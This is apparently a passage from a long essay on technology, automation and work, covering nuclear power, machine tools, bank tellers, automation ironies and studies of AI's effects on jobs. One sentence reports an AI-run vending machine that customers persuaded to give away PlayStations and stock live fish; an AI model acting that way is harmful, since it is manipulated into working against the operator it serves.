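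The running reactor and the heat that remains after shutdown create the need for vigilance, while the waste creates most of the need for longevity. Plutonium-239, which forms in reactor fuel, takes about 24,000 years to lose half of its radioactivity, and about a thousandth remains after 240,000 years. No government or company has lasted even 2,400 years. Weinberg hoped that burying waste in salt would reduce the need for guards, but he still expected a permanent group of experts to keep watch over nuclear sites.

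Nuclear Green objects that Weinberg's own laboratory had already developed a solution, the molten-salt reactor. Its liquid fuel could in principle let operators remove waste and keep using the long-lived material. But even an ideal version would leave caesium-137 and strontium-90, which need about 300 years to fall to a thousandth of their original radioactivity. Better technology could greatly shorten the time that waste must be managed, but that time would still be longer than most institutions last. The laboratory's experimental molten-salt reactor, shut down in 1969, also needed an expensive clean-up after inspectors in 1994 found that uranium had moved out of the stored fuel.

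Weinberg also worried about public consent. In the 1970s, American voters rejected proposals to halt nuclear construction by about two to one. The industry took this as support, but Weinberg concluded in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* that a major energy source would not survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it. Germany later abandoned nuclear power. France kept its reactors despite large protests, perhaps because so few people had a say in the decision to build them and the country soon depended on nuclear power.

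### Weapons and the Manhattan Project

Civilian nuclear power did not displace the bomb, partly because the two share materials and skills. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

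The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was less ambitious. Five countries that already had the bomb kept it and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian technology. Nine countries now have them, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy had feared by the 1970s. The treaty is probably one reason, along with American promises to defend allies. But India, which never signed, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

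The Trump administration has compared its Genesis initiative on AI to the Manhattan Project, as the historian Adam Tooze noted in an October 2026 newspaper column. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the comparison is misleading because the two are funded differently. The government paid for the bomb, so cancelling it "would not have caused a massive stock market crash", a point he credits to a colleague. Private investors and lenders are paying for much of today's AI, and they would lose heavily if it stopped. Tooze acknowledges that the arms race also involved commercial interests. His column cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, much of it with private contractors who lobbied for continued spending.

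He is right about the investors, but the Manhattan Project had none and was still hard to stop. It began as a race with Germany, whose effort had mostly stopped by the end of 1943. The Americans continued even after Germany surrendered. The Diff's *Longreads open thread 145* summarises the writer Brian Potter's explanation that they did so because of the war with Japan and because officials feared having spent unprecedented sums on a bomb that did not help to win it.

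Civilian reactors are closer to the kind of project Tooze has in mind, because American utilities paid for them largely with borrowed money. The utilities still abandoned many reactors once they became too expensive to finish. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State, began building five reactors and completed one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

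## Computers and programmable machines

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing mathematical tables among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group turned them into step-by-step instructions, and 60 to 80 people who knew only basic arithmetic did the adding and subtracting. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later designed a machine to do the arithmetic instead.

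During the Second World War, the US Army employed women at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate the paths of artillery shells. One path took about 20 hours with a desk calculator. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the Army unveiled there in 1946, needed about 30 seconds. Electronic computers eliminated the job of doing arithmetic all day, but some of the people who had held it took up the new work of programming. Six of the women at Pennsylvania became ENIAC's first programmers. At the Langley aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of Black women who worked as human computers, later learned to program and taught her staff.

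Machines could take over this arithmetic because somebody had already written down every step. A program can contain decisions as well as sums. A payroll program can check whether someone worked more than 40 hours and add overtime only if they did. A power loom repeated the same motions whatever happened, but a computer could vary its next step according to rules a programmer had written.

### Routine tasks

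*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) used this limit to explain which workers computers would replace. It calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Driving through city traffic is routine in the everyday sense for most adults, but it did not meet this definition in 2003 because nobody could write down rules for it that a machine could follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the difficulty in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell."

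| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line: computers substitute | Driving through city traffic: little effect |
| Mental | Bookkeeping: computers substitute | Managing people, solving new problems: computers complement |

The boundary between tasks that machines can and cannot do can move. Engineers can sometimes make a task routine by simplifying its surroundings, for example by having every windscreen arrive in exactly the same position. Machines that learn from examples instead of written rules have since learned to drive in cities.

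Computers complement non-routine work because that work uses the results of routine work. A lawyer can build a better case after a quick search of every relevant judgment. The three economists express this in a simple model:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, N is non-routine work, and β is the weight of non-routine work. R and C are added because people and computers can do the same routine work, so people cannot charge more for it than a computer costs. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, pay for each unit of routine work also halves. Firms then use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work, which doubles the pay for non-routine work. People who can do either kind switch to non-routine work, and computers do all the additional routine work.

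To test the model, they used the US Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners visited workplaces and rated what more than 12,000 occupations required. They ranked American jobs on each type of task, setting the 1960 average at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for analysis rose by 6.8 points and for managing and communicating by 11.5. Routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, though both had grown in the 1960s. Gray found that electrification had raised relative demand for clerical work, and computers later took over much of that work.

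Industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. The same industries had shown no such pattern in the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers, which suggests that computers contributed to the change. Rising education cannot fully explain the shift, because tasks also changed among workers with the same schooling. Tasks changed within individual jobs too. In 1976 an official careers handbook said secretaries relieved their employers of "routine duties", while the 2000 edition said they trained new staff and did research on the Internet.

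The direction of the change is better established than its size. The measures of tasks are fairly crude. Finger dexterity serves as the measure of routine manual work, for example, although non-routine work such as surgery also requires it. With a broader set of ratings, the link between computers and the decline in routine mental work was clear only in the 1990s. Autor, Levy and Murnane calculated that changes in tasks could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, but they call the estimate illustrative because firms choose computers and tasks together.

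Many routine jobs had paid middling wages. *Why are there still so many jobs* (Autor, 2015) describes wage gains going disproportionately to people at the top and bottom of the labour market. Managers at the top gained from computers, while cleaners at the bottom did work that computers could not do.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Handing out cash and taking deposits are routine tasks, and American banks began installing machines for them in the 1970s. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) puts the cost to a bank at 27 cents for a machine transaction and $1.07 for one handled by a teller. Yet the number of tellers did not fall for decades. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, citing Autor, gives 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, when there were about 400,000 cash machines.

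Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) gives two reasons why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers' jobs. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but 13 in 2004, and banks competed for customers by opening 43% more urban branches. Second, tellers spent more time on work the machines could not do, such as getting to know small-business owners and selling them loans.

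These figures do not quite explain why employment held up. A city with 100 branches and 20 tellers at each would have 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers at each, it would have 1,859, or 7% fewer. The extra branches therefore made up for most of the lost jobs, but the growth in total employment must have come from somewhere else.

The new branches also had causes other than cash machines. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, attribute the long expansion to deregulation, which set off a wave of mergers in the 1980s and 1990s. States had restricted where banks could open branches, and once those limits were lifted, many banks would probably have expanded even without cash machines. The case shows that employment can survive the automation of a job's main task, but it is weak evidence that automation itself created the offsetting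 demand for workers.

The number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by about 20,000 by 2023. Customers could now pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones, so they had less reason to visit. Narayanan and his co-authors found that banks were most likely to close branches where customers readily moved their money to get better interest rates. These customers tended to be younger and better educated, and were quick to adopt mobile banking. The pandemic sped up the closures, with more than 4,000 in 2020.

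With fewer branches, banks employed fewer tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 502,700 in 2016. Its occupational profile, *Tellers*, counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Selling loans does not seem to have made the job highly skilled. Tellers still typically need only a high-school diploma and short training, and their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

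Oks argues that the cash machine took over tasks inside the branch, while the smartphone removed the need for a branch. The timing fits his account. The teller's personal work had depended on customers coming in for something else, so it declined when they stopped coming. But he overstates the case when he says the United States has far fewer tellers than when the cash machine arrived, because his recent figures count only full-time workers. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the total at just under 300,000 in 1970, slightly below the bureau's total for 2025, though tellers have become a much smaller share of the workforce.

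### Why some clerks' pay rose and others' fell

The routine-task model explains why demand for some jobs fell, but not why wages did not consistently fall in the occupations that computers affected most. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on which of an occupation's tasks a machine takes over.

Each worker in an occupation has to be able to do all the tasks that remain in it. If a machine takes the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls. Two kinds of clerk in the United States illustrate the difference:

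| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took over | Simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Expert tasks, such as computing prices |
| What remained | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting, weighing and stocking goods |
| Employment, 1980 → 2018 | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | 0.54 million → 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 → $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 → $12.43 (−13%) |

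To see whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They used software to match descriptions with similar meanings and identify which tasks had disappeared, stayed or been added. They judged how expert a task was by its description, counting rare words that appear mainly in one field, such as plumbing or engineering, as signs of expertise.

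Occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones tended to have rising pay and falling employment relative to others, while those that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones tended to have the opposite. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall usually shrank. The number of a job's tasks that a computer can do is therefore a poor guide to how its pay will change.

Rare words are an indirect measure of skill, but occupations with more of them did pay more. The number of bookkeepers may also have fallen because software made each one so productive that firms needed fewer, even if plenty of people were qualified. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, which their model rules out by assumption. The inventory clerks fit the theory better. Warehouse growth would explain why their numbers rose, but higher demand alone should have raised their pay.

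The theory also treats a rise in an occupation's average pay as a gain for the occupation, but some of its workers may not share that gain. About half a million bookkeeping jobs disappeared, and clerks who could do only the simple tasks may have been among those who left.

### Who programs the machine tool?

Unlike bookkeepers, machinists risked losing the expert part of their work. A machinist reads a drawing, decides how fast and how deep to cut, and guides the tool through the metal. In the 1940s engineers developed two ways to automate this work.

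General Electric built a record-playback system at Schenectady, New York, in 1946–47. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the tool's movements on tape, and playing the tape made the machine repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from the drawing and coded it as numbers for the machine to follow, so no machinist had to make the part first.

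The Air Force paid for most of the early work on numerical control, much of it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later bought machines for its contractors. *Social Choice in Machine Design* reports that the military spent $62 million on development alone and that the machines were too expensive for small firms. Record-playback was simpler and cheaper, but few companies used it.

The historian David Noble thought numerical control prevailed over record-playback more because of power than engineering. His *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) attacked technological determinism, the view that a technology's nature largely fixes its effects on society, and he expanded the argument in *Forces of Production* (1984). Record-playback relied on the machinist to set the speed and the method, and so, in effect, how much work got done. General Electric and other manufacturers had just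 been through the major strikes of 1946, and numerical control offered a way to move those decisions to the office. Noble quotes a General Electric engineer who said this and saw nothing wrong with it. The Air Force wanted complicated parts made exactly to its specifications, and it could afford methods that ordinary businesses could not.

The usual technical explanation is that record-playback could only copy what a machinist could already do. New aircraft needed parts with surfaces that curved in several directions, which were extremely hard to cut by hand. A recording also preserved the machinist's small errors, and a design change could mean making the part again. With numerical control, engineers could correct the program and send it to another factory.

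This explains the Air Force's choice well. It is less convincing for the many factories that made simpler parts, where record-playback might have been good enough. But once the Air Force had paid to develop numerical control, other firms had good reason to adopt it, so its success does not show that managers everywhere wanted to weaken machinists.

Record-playback could also put machinists out of work. Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in General Electric's publicity department, described this in his 1952 novel *Player Piano*, in which engineers record the movements of an excellent machinist and then no longer need him. A real employer could have done the same, but it would have needed a machinist again to make the recording for each new part.

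Numerical control also did not require programming to be done in an office. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-making company in Michigan, criticized Noble's book in *The New York Review of Books*. He wrote that large aerospace firms, where programmers and machine operators were separate, had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most were in small workshops, where he thought the technology was "the opposite of deskilling". In the same publication, the journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, praised its history but doubted that automation almost always deskilled workers.

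Kuttner sold this kind of technology, so he was not neutral, but his example separates two decisions that Noble's comparison treats as one. A company chose a type of machine, and it also chose who would program it. In the 1970s cheap microprocessors made it practical to write and edit programs at the machine itself. Some employers then let machinists do this, while others with much the same equipment kept programming in the office. Noble's explanation is stronger for the choice of who programmed the machines than for the choice of machine.

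Running numerically controlled machines in large plants also took more skill than managers had expected. Tools wore down, metal varied in hardness and programs contained mistakes, so an operator who only watched could let the machine ruin an expensive part. In the late 1960s General Electric tried giving machinists at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, more say over how they ran these machines. Noble reports that the company ended the experiment some years later because managers did not want to give up their authority.

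### Licklider's partnership

In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which proposed a partnership between people and computers. Acemoglu and colleagues quote his hope that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". Computer users at the time mostly handed in a whole job as a stack of punched cards and came back later for the answer, so they had to know the exact question in advance.

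Licklider recorded his own working day and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He searched for information, converted figures to the same units and plotted graphs. In one case he spent several hours on calculations to make six sets of experimental results comparable, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He wanted the computer to do this preparation immediately, while the person set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results. The electronic spreadsheet, first sold in shops in 1979, works much this way. An analyst can change one assumption and immediately see how it affects the profit forecast.

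Other researchers aimed for full automation. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, but defended the partnership between people and computers as the best arrangement until then, whether that took 10 years or 500. From 1962 he ran a computing programme at the US Defense Department's research agency, where he funded computers that many people could use directly at the same time.

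Licklider's partnership between person and computer extended the capability of the person asking the questions, but it could still replace other people. Scientists and managers had often paid assistants to do the calculating and plotting that Licklider wanted to hand to a machine. A spreadsheet, likewise, may help an analyst think while taking over all of a clerk's work.

The two aims also require different degrees of reliability. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an automatic system has to work almost flawlessly, whereas a tool such as a stethoscope can be useful even if it sometimes misleads, because a doctor interprets what it picks up. When designers cannot make an automatic system that reliable, they often have a person watch it and take over if it fails.

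### Bainbridge on operators who only watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a human backup for an automated system often works badly. She studied plants such as chemical works and steelworks, where computers had taken over much of the control. Designers considered people unreliable, so they automated the parts they understood and left the rest to the operator, who usually had to monitor the system and step in during an emergency.

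She gave several reasons why an operator who only monitors will struggle to step in:

- **Skill fades without practice.** An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, with few actions. Someone out of practice may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth.
- **Understanding depends on recent involvement.** An operator who has been running a plant knows what it has just done and what it is likely to do next. One who has been watching has to work this out while the emergency develops. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition.
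- **People are poor at watching for rare events.** Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens.

An alarm can alert an inattentive operator, but it can't restore lost skill. An emergency is also likely to be harder than ordinary operation, since the automatic system has already failed to handle it. Better automation can make this worse, because operators get less practice when failures are rare. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training. She also warned that early systems could rely on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, but the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

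Her remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. But manual control may be costly or dangerous in some plants, and a simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers have thought of.

Research on pilots supports part of her argument. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. In this small group, mental skills had suffered more than manual ones. Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration had advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more often.

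## AI assistants and agents at work

Modern AI systems learn from examples, so programmers no longer have to write down every step of a task. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses a very large set of numbers to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In training, software compares each prediction with the real next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then train the model further on good answers and on problems whose solutions they can check. Nobody could list all the rules that the finished model follows.

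Acemoglu and colleagues point out that there is no single best way to write a legal brief, remodel a kitchen or care for a cancer patient. Such work fell outside the routine tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to take over. AI can now help with much of it and do some of it by itself.

An AI assistant handles one request at a time, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent starts from a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The model first produces a command to search the shop's code for the payment section. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model uses that result to produce the next command, perhaps to change a line or run a test. The cycle continues until the model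 reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. The programmer then decides whether to accept the repair.

The same model can work as an assistant or as an agent, so users and their employers often decide whether it extends a person's work or takes it over.

### What people produce with AI

One of the first large workplace studies followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers got it at different times, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare those who had it with those still waiting. In 2025 they reported that the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. Beginners gained most, while the most experienced workers got only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including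 those of the best workers, so it passed some of their expertise on to beginners.

AI can increase the work done on one task by much more than it increases the number of finished products. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Much faster coding can lead to only a modest increase in releases, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and publishing it. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 77% as long (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), so the same people can release 30% more programs. Even if coding took no time at all, they could release only 56% more. The 36% is invented for illustration, and more code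 is not quite the same as faster coding. Factory owners met a similar limit when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts.

Scientific papers provide further evidence of how AI changes shared work. PLOS ONE, a large scientific journal, publishes a statement of which of 14 roles, such as software, analysis or writing, each author played. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examines these statements in 117,211 papers from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, fewer people took part in each task than the earlier trend implied, particularly in devising the research, carrying it out and writing it up. Researchers also had narrower roles that overlapped less with those of their co-authors. These changes were much larger in teams whose members had never worked together than in teams of established collaborators.

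This could mean that AI extends one team member's capability while substituting for another's. A researcher who used to ask a colleague for help with a draft can ask a language model instead, doing more alone while the colleague does less. But the study uses ChatGPT's release to mark the change and does not identify which teams used AI, so other changes after the pandemic may explain part of it.

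### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, including only firms that were in the data for the whole period. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much language models could speed up the tasks in each job. Software developers rank near the top and electricians near the bottom.

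The data showed no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than in the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

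Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Departures fell in both kinds of job, and base pay did not diverge in the same way.

The study also tried to separate substitution from extension, using data from the AI company Anthropic on conversations with its model Claude. The data included estimates of how often people handed each task over to Claude and how often they worked through it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly handed work over. A rise of one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) in this kind of use went with a fall of about 10 percentage points. There was no such fall in occupations with more collaborative use, where employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This pattern is what one would expect if handing work over substitutes for workers and collaboration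 extends what they can do, though Claude users may not represent everyone who uses AI.

One proposed explanation is that language models learn from text, so they reproduce what textbooks and manuals contain better than what people pick up through practice. A new graduate has plenty of textbook knowledge but little that comes from practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their own checks show why. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed of the five groups, for workers aged 22 to 25, after adjusting for other differences between occupations:

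| Adjustment | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8 points (could be zero) |

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. That explanation looks weak, because adjusting for interest rates makes no difference and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

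Education is a bigger problem because exposed occupations employ more graduates, so the study cannot easily distinguish an effect of AI from a worse job market for graduates in general. Adjusting for education may also remove part of a real effect, if AI hurts graduates because it does the work they trained for. A similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that education does not fully explain it. But exposed and unexposed jobs had already followed different trends during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, add that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

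In a September 2026 study, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be right, because young people who cannot get a job exposed to AI may take a different one, as many young women did when telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists may have blamed AI for an effect of working from home. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do at home, and rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Beginners take up their senior colleagues' time, which employers accept partly because beginners become more useful as they learn. If remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, hiring an experienced person becomes more attractive.

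Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

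Exposure measures only which jobs people could do from home, so another comparison used what employers actually offered. Among firms whose mix of occupations suited remote work equally well, those that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI. The timing of the decline also supports this view. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The newsletter suggests the two causes are linked, because remote work broke office jobs into separate tasks that machines could handle more easily.

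When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap narrowed only from 18 points to 15. The studies differ partly because Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring, which can fall when firms hire more experienced people even if they hire as many juniors as before, whereas the payroll study counts young people in work. Remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but it does not easily explain why the gap was still growing in mid-2026, or why young workers lost the most ground where people use AI to automate. Lambert and Schindler limit their claim to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

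Comparing AI users with non-users avoids some of this confusion. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did so in Denmark by linking surveys about AI to official records of earnings and hours. Esposito and Zhang report that this study ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption. That is reassuring for people who already have jobs, but it is weaker evidence about beginners whom firms never hired.

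### Four technologies on one timeline

If AI does reduce some kinds of work, the next question is how soon new work might replace it. Esposito and Zhang look for an answer in earlier technologies by counting years from the "first usable product" of each:

| Technology | Starting point | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896, power line from Niagara Falls | A tenth of factory power after 8 years |
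| Personal computer | 1977, first mass-market machines | 25% of workers after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995, opening to business | 16% of workers after about 2 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019, GPT-2 | 33% of workers after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

American firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers have. A Census Bureau survey found that 24% of firms used it in at least one part of the business by October 2026, up from 17% in November 2025.

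The comparison depends heavily on the starting points. Few workers ever used GPT-2, an early language model that mostly continued whatever text it received. If we count from ChatGPT instead of GPT-2, AI reached 45% of workers in less than four years, faster than either the computer or the internet. For electricity, counting from 1882, when Edison began selling power, would lengthen the interval from 8 years to 22. The table also mixes shares of workers with a share of horsepower. It supports the claim that AI is spreading quickly by historical standards, but it cannot show that AI has reached the stage computers were at in 1984.

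The paper is more useful in explaining why job losses show first. An established software company can use AI to answer customers' questions as soon as the system works well enough, because it already has the customers. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, win approvals and find buyers, and may work alone and unpaid for months before hiring anyone. Official statistics add to the delay because they count employees first, founders and freelancers later, and new job titles last.

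Esposito and Zhang model what happens when AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project takes 25% less effort. If the efficiency improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.2% and recover after roughly seven years. These results assume that existing firms need time to sell more. Without that assumption, even a sudden improvement reduces hours by less than 0.1%. If people respond strongly to higher incomes by working less, hours are still slightly below their old level after 15 years, though people consume more.

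Of the four technologies, only computing provides evidence on whether losses or gains came first. In industries more exposed to automation patents, firms founded before 1977 had clearly fallen behind by 1982. By 1998, newer firms in those industries appeared to have made up nearly two-thirds of the shortfall, but the margins of error were larger than the estimates. Esposito and Zhang also report that firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a new firm can only add jobs in its first year. New firms therefore account for much of job growth whether or not a new technology is spreading.

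The order of job gains and losses also varied in earlier cases. Spinning machines created work for weavers in Lancashire almost immediately, but that work collapsed a generation later. American banks kept their tellers for decades after the first cash machines, then cut their numbers. Losses may well come first with AI, but one well-measured case cannot establish a general rule, and none of the four shows how long the gains will take to follow.

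Current data do not settle whether language models affect employment. Up to early 2026, industries more exposed to them had neither lost more jobs at existing workplaces nor gained more at new ones. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this result for a technology that spreads over seven years, but they acknowledge that a technology with no effect on employment would produce it too. Other studies they cite find 10–20% more new businesses in industries where AI is most helpful to founders, although many of these businesses may never employ anyone.

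### Are fallible systems worth more as collaborators?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, because it makes mistakes. A spreadsheet follows its rules exactly, so a company can trust it to add up the accounts. AI can improvise, which helps with unusual cases but makes it less trustworthy on its own. In one of their examples, an AI-run vending machine gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish after customers persuaded it to. An expert who uses AI for advice can ignore such ideas.

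MIT Sloan describes two AI tools in use. The equipment maker Schneider Electric has one that suggests next steps to technicians tracing faults and halves the time they need for maintenance reports. The US Patent Office gives its examiners a search tool that finds related documents by meaning instead of keyword. Examiners' judgement becomes more valuable if they use the time saved to study applications more deeply, but if they only finish sooner, the office needs fewer hours of their work.

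The need for someone to catch AI's errors protects fewer jobs than the argument suggests. Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to write a report. AI drafts one in seconds, the person takes 10 minutes to check it, and 30% of the drafts are so poor that the person has to start again. The average report then takes 28 minutes (10 + 0.3 × 60), so five people can do what ten did before. In Esposito and Zhang's model, firms likewise adopt AI once computing, checking and correcting together cost less than human work. The ease of checking therefore matters as well as the number of errors. A programmer can test a piece of code in minutes, but a doctor may not discover a wrong diagnosis for months.

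Keeping a person in the job does not necessarily keep that person's expertise valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an "Aviation Maintenance Automator" that uses cameras on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through an aircraft repair. The worker would still do the repair by hand, but airlines would have no reason to pay for a trained mechanic's knowledge.

Greater reliability would further weaken the case for collaboration. If only 5% of the drafts failed, the average report would take 13 minutes, and if nobody needed to check them, it would take almost no time. Small improvements matter even more for agents because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that to 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures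 only illustrate how a modest improvement could reduce the supervision a long task needs from constant to occasional.

AI has clearly become more capable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best score on a set of software-engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The exact scores should be read with some caution because OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a widely used version of the test contained faulty problems and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Even a system that solves 72% of problems is risky to leave unsupervised if nobody can tell which 28% it will get wrong. Better evidence of reliability would come from companies that stopped checking an agent's work and did not suffer costly mistakes.

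Until companies can safely leave AI unsupervised, they need people who can recognise a bad legal brief or dangerous code. Most people learn this by doing simpler versions of the work in junior jobs. If firms hire fewer beginners because AI can do beginners' work, they may later run short of people able to supervise the AI, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants.

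## How far societies chose the outcome

A company can choose whether to give beginners' work to AI, but it may not feel free to refuse if its rivals do so and cut their prices. It is similarly unclear how freely whole societies can choose. Most historians now reject technological determinism, as Noble did in his study of machine tools, but it is still common in politics. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans. *Momentum* agrees that "technology is not fate", but says people are clearly not free to make whatever they please.

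### Heilbroner's soft determinism

Karl Marx wrote that hand mills produce a society of feudal lords and steam mills a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Heilbroner defended a cautious version of this idea in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967).

He argued that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Inventors need the right knowledge and an industry that can build what they design. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy in ancient times, but James Watt's engine needed workshops that could make a large iron cylinder accurately enough to fit a piston.

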